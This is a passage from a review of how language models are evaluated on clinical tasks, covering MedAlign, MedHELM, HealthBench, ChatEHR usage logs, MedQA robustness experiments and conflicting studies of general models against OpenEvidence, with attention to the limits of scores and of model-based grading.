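Fleming and colleagues recruited 15 clinicians at Stanford's medical centre by email and gave them an online form. Each clinician imagined a typical situation from their own practice and wrote an instruction for an AI assistant that would make the work easier, faster and less stressful. They also noted which parts of the patient's record the assistant would need, when they would use the instruction, and whether it applied to patients generally or only to those with certain conditions.

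Clinicians submitted 1,314 instructions through the form. Fleming and colleagues removed those worded almost the same as another, which left 983. Of these, only the 407 that the clinicians had marked as suitable for patients generally went on to the next stage.

To find a patient record that fit each instruction, the team combined the instruction's text with the clinician's notes about when to use it, then ran a keyword search over the records of 77,200 patients. They checked the five best matches by hand. For 303 instructions (74%), at least one of the five records was relevant, while a record picked at random was relevant 38% of the time. The team matched these 303 instructions to 276 patients, since some patients had more than one.

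Finally, a clinician who had not submitted the instruction read the record and wrote a brief reference answer, as if the instruction had arrived on the date of the record's last entry.

Collecting the requests first allowed most of the work to be done without giving contributors access to patient data. But each clinician had a certain kind of patient in mind, and the search could return a quite different one.

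### What the clinicians requested

A practising clinician sorted the instructions into six categories. The last two columns compare all the requests with those that received a reference answer.

| Category | Example | All 983 | 303 with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve and summarise | Summarise the latest annual check-up | 667 (68%) | 223 (74%) |
| Care planning | Summarise the asthma care plan, with tests and past attacks | 136 (14%) | 22 (7%) |
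| Calculation and scoring | Find the risk of a stroke in the next week | 70 (7%) | 13 (4%) |
| Diagnosis support | Suggest possible diagnoses from the history so far | 33 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Translation | Put instructions for a scan into French | 2 (<1%) | 0 |
| Other | Choose which patients to discharge first | 75 (8%) | 41 (14%) |

Fleming and colleagues treat care planning and diagnosis support as the work that licensing exams cover. Together these made up 17% of the requests, while retrieving and summarising made up 68%. Summaries and simple retrieval also made up more than half of all tasks in the later logs from Duke's Scout.

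The 17% is approximate. Removing near-duplicates cut 38% of the care-planning requests but only 23% of the retrieval requests. When several clinicians send in the same request, that suggests it is common, but the cleaned list no longer shows this. In the original 1,314 requests, the two exam-like categories made up 20%. However, some requests in those categories are not much like exam questions. The asthma request counts as care planning, but a model could answer it only by reading the patient's record.

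Most often, the original requests in the retrieval group were about past symptoms, treatments and operations. The next most common topics were imaging, personal details such as insurance and emergency contacts, and medications, in that order. Only one request was about billing, although clinicians in the earlier survey put processing billing information among the 15 activities they most wanted to automate. MedAlign also has no category for drafting documents, which made up about a sixth of the tasks at Duke.

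### MedAlign by its own standard

MedAlign avoids two of the three faults that Fleming and colleagues criticised in other datasets. It uses no templates, and its records combine years of notes with coded data. It does less well on the third, which is poor coverage of different specialties and clinicians' true needs.

Of the original instructions, 492 came from internal medicine, 402 from radiology and 320 from neurology, which together make up 92% of the total. The other four of the dataset's seven specialties were cardiology with 71, oncology with 14, surgery with 12 and primary care with three. One clinician wrote 278 instructions, about a fifth of the total. Because so few instructions came from surgery and primary care, a good score is weak evidence of how well a model would serve a surgeon or a family doctor.

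Selecting which instructions to answer narrowed the benchmark further. Instructions had to apply to patients in general, which removed many requests tied to a disease, such as those about an asthma plan. Care planning fell from 136 requests to 22, and diagnosis support from 33 to four. A model could fail all 26 remaining requests in these two categories and lose less than nine percentage points. The full list of 983 requests is therefore better evidence of what clinicians want than the 303 scored items are.

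The requests also came from clinicians' imaginations. The Los Angeles study showed that physicians are poor at recalling their own information needs, so MedAlign's contributors may have listed the kinds of request that came easily to mind and forgotten others. Still, practising clinicians chose every request, which was not true of most earlier datasets.

### Model scores on MedAlign

In 2023, nine clinicians judged answers from GPT-4 and three smaller models without knowing which model wrote each one. They marked an answer incorrect if it was clinically inappropriate, contained an error that would change its meaning for a doctor, or did not address the request.

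GPT-4 was correct on 60.1% of the requests when it could read about 32,000 tokens of each record, and on 51.8% when it could read about 2,000. It was correct on 65.0% when it read the whole record in steps, starting with the oldest part and updating its answer after each one. The smaller models, two versions of Vicuña and one of MPT, scored between 32% and 35%. With 303 requests, each figure could be off by five or six points by chance.

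The result for the shortest window is surprising, because 2,000 tokens is about 3% of the median record. GPT-4 saw the most recent entries, and many requests may have been about recent events. Some vague answers may also have passed because they contained nothing wrong. Either way, MedAlign's questions require less searching than the length of its records suggests.

Clinicians marked more of the stepwise answers correct, but on average they ranked them just below GPT-4's answers from a single reading. Unneeded detail may be one reason. For the request about statins, GPT-4's stepwise answer correctly reported that the patient had taken them, but it also described her hip pain, a blood clot in her calf and the removal of a fatty lump. Microsoft's content filter blocked the single-reading answer, and the clinicians counted that as an error.

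Fleming and colleagues also compared groups of patients and found that the stepwise version was correct on 87% of requests about Asian patients and 57% of those about white patients. The difference could reflect bias in the model, but each patient came with different requests, so those about Asian patients may have been easier.

Newer scores come from MedHELM, a larger collection of tests that includes MedAlign. Three language models graded the answers, and their grades were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with 0.82, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 with 0.80. GPT-4o scored 0.71, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 were lowest at 0.67. These scores can't be compared with the 2023 percentages, because a partly correct answer can earn a high grade on the new scale. All of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores don't directly measure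 the much stronger models now in use.

### The difficulty of scoring free text

Clinicians do not fully agree on which answers are best. For 50 of the MedAlign requests, three clinicians each ranked the six sets of answers. Fleming and colleagues measured their agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of items at a time. If C is the number of pairs that both people put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside:

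tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The clinicians averaged 0.44. Six answers make 15 pairs, so two clinicians typically put about 11 of them in the same order.

Asking clinicians to rank every new model's answers would be slow and expensive, so researchers often use automatic measures. The oldest of these count shared words. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. One model's wrong answer about statins, "No, she has never been on a statin before," shares seven words in order with the fullest reference answer, which begins "Yes, she has been on a statin before". Another clinician's correct answer, which named two of the drugs, shares only six, so the false answer is the closer match by this measure.

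Fleming and colleagues tested 13 automatic measures against the clinicians' rankings. COMET, a measure developed for machine translation, agreed with the rankings most closely, with a tau of 0.37. It compares an answer with both the reference answer and passages from the record. BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words, reached 0.34, and ROUGE-L reached 0.27. Two measures of coherence and consistency reached only 0.09.

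COMET's result is not far below the agreement between clinicians, but it was weakest at separating models of similar strength, which anyone tracking progress needs to do. It reliably placed GPT-4 above Vicuña and Vicuña above MPT, where the differences were large. It did not always preserve the clinicians' order among the three GPT-4 set-ups or between the two Vicuña models. Fleming and colleagues nevertheless relied on COMET and BERTScore alone when they compared medically tuned models with the general models they were built on.

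### MedHELM

While MedAlign covers requests about one patient's record, MedHELM is meant to cover nearly everything that clinicians, researchers and office staff in a health system might ask a language model to do. In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) started with tasks from the *JAMA* review of earlier evaluations and, with a clinician's help, organized them into a list of 98. Then 29 clinicians from 14 specialties reviewed the list and rated its coverage 4.2 out of 5 on average. Their 107 comments led to a final list of 121 tasks in 22 groups and five broad categories.

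The reviewers also sorted the groups into the five categories, and 96.7% of their choices matched the intended ones. This mainly shows that the headings are clear, though Bedi and colleagues take it as a sign that the list reflects how health professionals think about their work. The list started from tasks researchers had already tested, so a neglected task could be included only if someone thought to add it. The list also doesn't show how often each task comes up.

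The team assembled 37 benchmarks to cover the 22 groups. Nineteen already existed, including MedQA and MedAlign, five came from datasets not previously used to test language models, and 13 were new. Several of the new ones test administrative work that older benchmarks did not cover, such as deciding whether to refer a patient to a hospice or to an ear, nose and throat clinic. Fourteen of the 37 are private. Outside researchers can submit a model for testing but cannot see the questions, which keeps the questions out of later models' training data.

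The table gives the range of average scores for nine models. A jury is a panel of three language models that grades free text. The other benchmarks have fixed answers that a program can check.

| Category | Benchmarks | Graded by a jury | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 8 | 5 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 6 | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 12 | 2 | 0.63–0.77 |
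| Medical research assistance | 6 | 0 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 5 | 0 | 0.53–0.63 |

Bedi and colleagues suggest that models do better at writing because they are good with language, and worse at administration because they saw little administrative material in training. Both explanations may be right, but the scoring may also contribute to the gap. The two highest-scoring categories depend most on the jury, whose members graded accuracy, completeness and clarity from 1 to 5. Each member gave an average of more than 4.7 for clarity, so a clear but wrong answer can earn that third of its grade almost automatically. By contrast, a program that checks a referral decision gives no credit for clear writing.

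Comparisons within one benchmark are safer. No model scored above 0.35 on calculating medical values from notes, assigning billing codes or turning questions into database queries. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini had the best overall records, each winning 66% of comparisons with other models. But the overall ranking counts every benchmark equally, so a rare task carries as much weight as a daily one, and 15 of the 22 groups have only one benchmark. A hospital choosing a model to write summaries would learn more from the few relevant results than from the overall ranking.

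A later release has results for 13 models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* page, which shows their answers to the exam questions, marks that part of the collection as saturated.

### Language models as judges

Bedi and colleagues checked their jury by having 20 clinicians grade 56 answers, 31 of them clinical notes and 25 replies to patients' questions. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The jury's agreement with the clinicians' average grade was 0.47, while agreement between pairs of clinicians averaged 0.43. They conclude that the jury can grade in place of clinicians.

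The preprint, *MedHELM* (2025), gives more detail. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Compared with clinicians' grades | All 56 answers | Clinical notes | Patients' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury of three models | 0.47 (0.10–0.69) | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.44 (0.05–0.67) | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.36 (0–0.63) | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Another clinician | 0.43 (0.30–0.59) | 0.46 | 0.52 |

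The intervals are so wide that the jury could be much worse than a clinician or clearly better. On each type of answer, one of the simpler measures did better than the jury. On clinical notes, the jury also agreed with clinicians less than clinicians agreed with one another. The comparison also favours the jury because its grades were compared with an average of several clinicians' grades, which smooths out individual quirks, while each clinician was compared with one colleague at a time.

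The jury consisted of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which were also among the nine models tested. A model might prefer answers written in its own style. When Bedi and colleagues tried other combinations of judges, the results correlated at more than 0.85 on average, and the best and worst models stayed the same on 12 of 13 datasets. A large effect from any one judge is therefore unlikely, but this check would not reveal a preference that all the judges share.

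One problem is that the jury used the same general instructions for every answer in a benchmark. A judge instructed only to check for completeness has to determine which facts matter for a particular patient. Bedi and colleagues suggest writing separate criteria for each item, and OpenAI had already done this for HealthBench.

### HealthBench and its professional version

HealthBench simulates conversations between a language model and either a member of the public or a health professional. The model under test writes the next reply. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria for judging the replies. Each criterion is written for a specific conversation, so one might require the model to send a patient to an emergency department and another to ask for a missing fact.

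GPT-4.1 grades the replies. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the model's grades matched those of doctors about as often as doctors matched each other. Splitting a grade into small decisions should make grading easier, because deciding whether a reply mentions a warning sign takes less skill than rating its overall quality. Most of the medical judgement then goes into writing the criteria, and if physicians leave out something important or require something unnecessary, even a perfect grader will repeat the mistake.

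Scores rose quickly in the benchmark's first year. OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o, 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. On a harder subset, GPT-4o scored zero and GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 46.2%.

Bedi and colleagues object that HealthBench is better suited to testing a chatbot that advises patients on its own than an assistant that works alongside a doctor. They argue that its criteria favour exhaustive and cautious replies, whereas a clinician may want a short answer and the chance to ask follow-up questions.

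OpenAI's next version addresses part of this objection. For *HealthBench Professional*, physicians held conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff. The conversations cover advice about care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each conversation. *MDIA* (2026), which tests a diagnostic system on the benchmark, reports that OpenAI began with 15,079 conversations from 50 countries and 26 specialties and kept 525. In 22% of those kept, the physician has already sent a second message refining the question.

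The 525 conversations are not a representative sample of what doctors ask. OpenAI chose them partly because they were difficult for its own leading models. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that the hardest ones appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. About a third came from "red teaming", in which physicians looked for the models' weaknesses. These conversations help find faults, but they reflect attempts to make a model fail more than what a doctor needed to know. The model is also given only the conversation, so the benchmark can't test whether it would find the relevant facts in a patient's record.

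OpenAI also collected replies from physicians, who worked within their own specialties with unlimited time and web access, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the physicians' replies scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8. By July 2026 the highest score on the tracking site LLM Reference was 60.5, for GPT-5.6 Sol.

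A specialist with unlimited time still missed more than half the available marks, which suggests that the criteria require many things a competent doctor would not think to write. Longer replies also have more chances to meet the criteria. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the benchmark adjusts for length, but the adjustment may not remove the whole advantage.

A separate comparison makes it less likely that the criteria alone explain the result. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians compared models' replies with those written by other physicians, again without a time limit. Across 3,500 reviewed replies, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on accuracy, communication and completeness, among other qualities. These were general health conversations, though, and writing good replies is only part of a doctor's work.

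OpenAI ran both comparisons, and it uses feedback from its network of physicians both to improve and to test its models. The models may therefore learn the preferences of the same group that set the standard. *MDIA* warns of conflicts of interest when the company that supplies a benchmark also sells the models.

EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes an independent study in *Nature Medicine* that compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate, two products made for doctors. GPT led on OpenAI's HealthBench with 88.0%, ahead of Gemini with 79.3% and Claude with 77.0%, but Gemini led on licensing exam questions. GPT may have an advantage on its maker's benchmark, or it may simply be better at conversation. All three general models beat both medical products on HealthBench and on real questions from physicians, so their lead does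 not depend on OpenAI's test. The 88.0% is far above the scores that OpenAI had published, which suggests that the study used a different selection of items, different scoring or a newer model.

### Tasks that require action

These benchmarks all grade a piece of text. *PhysicianBench* (2026) instead tests agents, which are models that can take a series of actions with software. The agents are given 100 tasks in a working record system, drawn from 21 specialties, such as following up an unexpected finding on a scan or investigating an abnormal blood test. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks and patient records in several rounds before approving them.

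Part of the scoring is easier when an agent acts on a record, because a program can check the record for the result, such as an order for a test. *InclusionMed* counts 670 checkpoints across the 100 tasks, although some need criteria for judging the agent's reasoning and notes. The physicians approved tasks that someone had already drafted, so the benchmark is weaker evidence than MedAlign of what clinicians would request. It also has only about five tasks per specialty, too few to show which specialties an agent serves well.

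### ChatEHR and the use of logs

Stanford's health system built ChatEHR, a tool that lets clinicians question a patient's full record from inside the hospital's software. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool's first months. Nigam Shah is also the senior author of MedAlign and MedHELM, so he has every reason to value benchmarks. The team used early MedHELM results to choose which models to offer, but found that no set of benchmarks could anticipate everything people would do with the tool.

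The ChatEHR team handles fixed and open-ended tasks differently. ChatEHR has seven automations, each of which performs one fixed task, such as looking for patients who may be suitable for hospice care. Clinicians can label a set of real cases for such a task in advance. The team runs the model on those cases before launch and again whenever a supplier changes or withdraws the model.

Two pilots in 2024 show why each job needs its own test. In an ear, nose and throat clinic, two thirds of the summaries that the system wrote before appointments were usable. When it summarized nurses' shifts, only one eighth were. MedHELM would count both jobs as writing clinical notes, one of the categories where models score best. Newer models might do better, but an average for note writing could not have predicted such a large difference between the two jobs.

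Nobody could write the test cases for the chat window in advance. Stanford opened it to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers in September 2025, and 1,075 people completed the training and became regular users. They held about 23,000 sessions in roughly three months. Shah and colleagues used software to group the requests and found 849 kinds of medical task. The most common was writing summaries, at 30.3% of queries, followed by reviewing the record for something specific, such as recent chemotherapy, at 27.6%. Clinicians who checked 100 of the labels agreed with about 74%, so the exact shares are uncertain.

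Only 10 of the 20 most common tasks matched any of the 121 on MedHELM's list. Some of the mismatch may come from how the software divided up the requests. But 29 clinicians had approved the list, and it came from the same institution, so this is good evidence that a panel of experts can overlook ordinary parts of the work.

Users can mark a reply with a thumb up or down, but only about 5% of them do. Two thirds of the marks were positive. Requests to identify what was keeping a patient in hospital were rated best, with 95.6% positive marks, compared with 72.6% for summaries of a patient's history. Users who respond may not be typical, and a doctor who has not read the whole record may approve a summary that contains a mistake.

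To look for such mistakes, Shah and colleagues examined 719 summaries from a tenth of the conversations. They counted hallucinations, which are statements with no basis in the record (such as a procedure that never appears there), and inaccuracies, which contradict the record (such as a laboratory value given as 5.0 when it was 3.5). They estimated 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary, though half of the summaries had one error or none. A manual review during the pilot found that most errors involved the order of events, numbers, who had done something, or the overall purpose of a patient's care.

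These are estimates by another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A program cut each summary into short pieces and searched the record for up to 200 passages related to each one, and Gemini judged whether the passages supported the piece. If the search missed the right passage, Gemini could count a true statement as a hallucination. It could also overlook a subtle error, and the method does not check for omitted facts. The count is most useful for tracking changes in the same system over time. It was 2.49 unsupported claims per summary during the pilot and 2.33 after the launch, a difference too small to show a clear improvement.

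Logs contain requests that no benchmark maker thought of, but they are poor for comparing models. Each request comes from a different clinician about a different patient, so a model with a higher approval rate may have received easier requests. Shah and colleagues recommend repeatedly comparing the logged tasks with existing benchmarks and using the gaps to decide which new benchmarks to build.

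## Whether a higher score means better clinical work

A benchmark score can mislead in three ways. It can overstate a model's ability, so that a model with a score of 90% makes the right decision far less often in a clinic. The model with the higher score can also be the worse one to use. Finally, developers who train a model to raise its score may make it worse at other clinical tasks.

A benchmark that scores every model too high or too low by the same amount can still rank them correctly, just as a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer. Ranking errors undermine claims of progress more, because those claims depend on newer models being better than older ones.

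### MedQA questions matched to real patients

Alaa and colleagues ran a small version of the check they had proposed, using notes from a large academic hospital. They took MedQA questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis and converted each answer to a standard medical code. They then found ten notes per question with that code under "Assessment and Plan", where the doctor writes what is wrong and what to do about it, and tested whether models could make the same decision for those ten patients without answer options.

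Their main measure, α, is the share of real cases a model gets right when it has answered the matching exam question correctly:

α = P(correct on real case | correct on MedQA)

| Model | MedQA accuracy | Real-case accuracy | α | Accuracy after a wrong MedQA answer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
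| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The MedQA exam overstated all seven models' accuracy on real cases. Exam scores also did not predict which models would do better on those cases, as the Spearman rank correlation between exam and real-case accuracy was about −0.04.

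Seven models are too few to show that there is no relation. A correlation near zero in a sample of this size is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.75 to 0.75. Two models also strongly affect the result. Without GPT-4 the correlation is 0.12, and without GPT-4 and Llama 3 it is 0.46.

GPT-4's result is especially hard to interpret because the model often gave no answer on the real notes. If those blanks counted as errors, its 28% partly measures how often it gave no answer. Its 71% on MedQA in this experiment is also odd, because published results collected in *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) put it at 86% in 2023. The text of the paper also ranks GPT-4 first on MedQA and names eight models, but the table ranks PMY MedLlama first and lists seven.

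The matching is also weak, because two patients can share a code and still need quite different decisions. An exam question might test whether a candidate knows to give aspirin after a heart attack, while a matched note might only record that a patient should continue his long-term aspirin. The comparison also treats the doctor's choice as the correct one, even when another drug would have been as good. Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the change of format, since the exam had answer options and the notes had none. Alaa and colleagues found that MedQA scores fell when they added more options.

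They also concluded that α was little better than a model's overall accuracy on real cases, and the difference is indeed only 1 to 14 percentage points. But the overall figure already includes the cases that α counts. A fairer comparison is with the cases matched to questions the model got wrong. If m is a model's MedQA accuracy and β is its accuracy on those other cases, and every question has ten cases, then:

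real-case accuracy = m × α + (1 − m) × β

The last column of the table is not in the paper and comes from solving for β. Biomerge was right on 49% of the real cases when it had answered the exam question correctly and on about 19% when it had not. For PMY MedLlama the figures are 45% and 9%. For GPT-4 the difference is only three percentage points, but for most of the models a correct exam answer was a fairly good sign that the model could handle similar patients. The experiment therefore gives some support for using MedQA to judge which topics a model knows, but none for using it to choose between models.

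### Exam questions with the right answer removed

A model that chooses a treatment for the right medical reasons should reject the other options when that treatment is removed from the list. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of the changed questions.

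All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem step by step. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81% to 43%, and the other three models lost between 26 and 37 points. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 15 points on the original questions to 41 on the altered ones.

Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. Another possibility is that the models learned from exams which options are usually wrong. In *None of the Others*, Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) made the same change to general exam questions, and some models then did worse than random guessing. The researchers suggest that these models had learned that "none of the others" is rarely the right answer. A model that had learned this could know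 the medicine and still choose the wrong answer.

People may have the same difficulty. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) found that average accuracy on general questions dropped from 63% to 29% when "None of the above" was the correct answer, and it describes similar patterns in humans. Nobody gave the 68 altered medical questions to doctors, so we don't know how far a competent doctor's score would have fallen.

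Newer models still have this weakness. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) tested 23 model set-ups on medical questions with the correct answer removed, and accuracy fell in 21 of them. The accuracy of D3-27B, the strongest overall, fell from 82% to 67%. On the questions it had originally answered correctly, it recognised that the answer was missing 70% of the time. The other 30% are worrying because, in a clinic, the right diagnosis is often one that nobody has considered yet.

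### Exam questions without options

Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from 2,576 questions taken from MedQA, Indian medical entrance exams and a set of practice cases called MedBullets. The average accuracy of the twelve models they tested was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them.

This drop probably exaggerates how much the models depend on hints. Many exam questions ask which of the listed choices is most likely, and without the list several answers can be reasonable. A language model graded each free-text answer by comparing it with the official one, so it would mark a sensible answer wrong if the examiners had chosen a different one. A human expert agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts, but that only confirms that the grading model could match answers accurately.

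Removing the answer options changed the models' scores more than their ranking. GPT-5.6 Luna, which tied for the highest MedQA score with options, also scored highest without them. In all six pairs of a larger and a smaller model from the same company, the larger model's lead grew without the options, from an average of 10.1 points to 13.4. The multiple-choice scores had understated the gap between larger and smaller models.

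Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested whether models had memorised the exams. They showed each model only the four options and asked it to write the question. The strongest models produced a matching question about a quarter of the time, which suggests that some of the questions were in their training data, though a model can also infer a question from distinctive options. Models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on the rest when the options were shown, and 14.5 points higher without options.

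However, memory can't explain most of the scores. Each model answered between 56% and 71% of the questions correctly but could not reconstruct them, and this was the largest group of questions for every model. Some of these questions may still have been in the training data, since a model can fail to reproduce a question it has seen.

Exam questions also start late in the diagnostic process, after someone has collected the facts, when a doctor needs the least help from a model. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, researchers at Mass General Brigham gave 21 models 29 standard cases in stages, following the order in which a doctor might receive the information. Technology Networks reports that every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the information, but that all were consistently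 poor at the earlier step of listing the possible diagnoses to investigate.

### Members of the public with a model's help

A model can also contain the right knowledge but fail to convey it to the user. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom in 2024 and gave them written scenarios about a patient with symptoms at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

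Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and named relevant conditions more often.

The transcripts show that knowledge was lost both before and after the models gave advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important symptoms, and across all the conversations the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time on average. The rest of the loss occurred when users had to decide which suggestions to accept, which was hard because the models offered an average of 2.2 conditions and only about a third were correct.

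Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. For each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they compared the MedQA score with the results of people using that model. The two were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases the model scored above 80% on MedQA while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. Simulations in which another language model played the patient did not predict how often real users would name the right conditions, and only weakly predicted how often they would choose the right action.

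Some of the missing correlation must be noise, because the tinnitus scenario had only six matching MedQA questions and one answer could move the score by 17 points. The study is also about lay people, who may leave out a symptom a doctor would recognise as important, and its models are now old. It is strong evidence that knowledge alone does not make a model a good adviser to the public. For clinicians, it identifies a step that could fail, but only studies of clinicians can show how often it does.

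### Evidence that scores carry over

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a public leaderboard of general language models and found that a model's size was the dominant predictor of its scores. Standard statistical methods for identifying separate abilities behind the scores mostly picked up size instead. After accounting for size, Kearns estimated abilities that predicted performance on tests left out of the analysis more accurately than an earlier method did. None of these tests were medical, but the tendency to do well across tests should make a very large difference between models on MedQA a fair sign that they also differ on other medical tasks.

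A medical exam can probably separate a strong model from a weak one, but it is much less reliable for choosing between two strong models. GPT-4 was far ahead of earlier models on licensing exams and well ahead of the smaller models on MedAlign. Kweon and colleagues compared 19 models, nearly three times as many as in Alaa's experiment, and found that MedQA rankings were moderately related to clinicians' grades.

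One dispute over medical search tools involved close competitors. In December 2025, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh et al., 2025) reported the first stage of the *Nature Medicine* comparison of three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models scored higher on 1,000 items from MedQA and HealthBench.

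The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) contains the reviewers' objections. One reviewer pointed out that the models might have seen both public benchmarks in training. GPT-4.1 was the only judge of the HealthBench answers, so one OpenAI model was grading another on an OpenAI benchmark. No physician had looked at any of the answers.

Vishwanath and colleagues took 100 questions that clinicians had put to a private version of GPT at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, and had 12 physicians grade the answers without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 1 to 4, the three general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, while the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate averaged 3.24 and 3.17. All 12 physicians ranked the general models higher, so in this study the group with the better benchmark scores was also the one physicians preferred.

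A second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), came to the opposite conclusion within weeks. It introduced Real-POCQi, the set of 620 questions from OpenEvidence users. Physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing their source, and preferred OpenEvidence's on accuracy, usefulness and three other qualities.

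| | Vishwanath and colleagues, physician stage | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100, from a hospital's private GPT | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Method | Score each answer from 1 to 4 | Choose the better of two answers |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
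| Result | General models ahead by about 0.3 points | OpenEvidence won more comparisons on accuracy than it lost, by 25 percentage points |

Both studies used real questions and practising physicians, so "realistic" tests can disagree with one another as well as with exams. The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Adam Rodman, a doctor who uses both kinds of tool, says in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for difficult cases. If other doctors do the same, each study drew its questions from the kind of work for which doctors already use the tool that did best in it.

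Different questions can't fully explain the conflicting results, because the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study also ranked OpenEvidence first on 187 questions from HealthBench. Vishwanath and colleagues, who used language models as judges, found the general models ahead on the same benchmark. The graders may therefore matter as much as the questions. When Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the answers, it strongly favoured its own, and a panel of three models produced rankings with almost no relation to the physicians' (the average correlation was −0.07). Answer length also had an effect. GPT-5.5 came last on accuracy and wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, but it won more often than it lost when its answer was longer.

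OpenEvidence had a commercial interest in the result and collected the data, though under a plan agreed with outside researchers, who did the analysis. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, 1.8% responded. Physicians without an account also preferred OpenEvidence, but less strongly. Neither study establishes which product is better, and neither involved searching a patient's record. Feng and colleagues excluded requests for summaries and documentation.

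### MedQA scores since 2020

The best MedQA score in 2020 was 36.7%. By 2022, a model trained specifically for the test had reached 50.3%. Codex, which OpenAI built mainly to write computer code, had scored 60.2%, about the pass mark for human candidates. A year later, GPT-4 and Google's Med-PaLM 2 both scored about 86%, one point below the figure Nananukul and Kejriwal give for human experts.

Top scores on MedQA have hardly moved since 2024. On Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard (2026), o1 still held first place in April 2026, 0.15 percentage points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because they all score so highly.

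No single test based on clinicians' requests covers the same period as the MedQA scores, so the table lists results from several such tests beside them, by model year. In the right-hand column, only the two HealthBench results can be compared with each other, because the others come from different tests.

| Year of model | MedQA | Tests closer to clinical work |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Codex, 60.2% | – |
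| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2, 86.5% | MedAlign: GPT-4, 65.0% |
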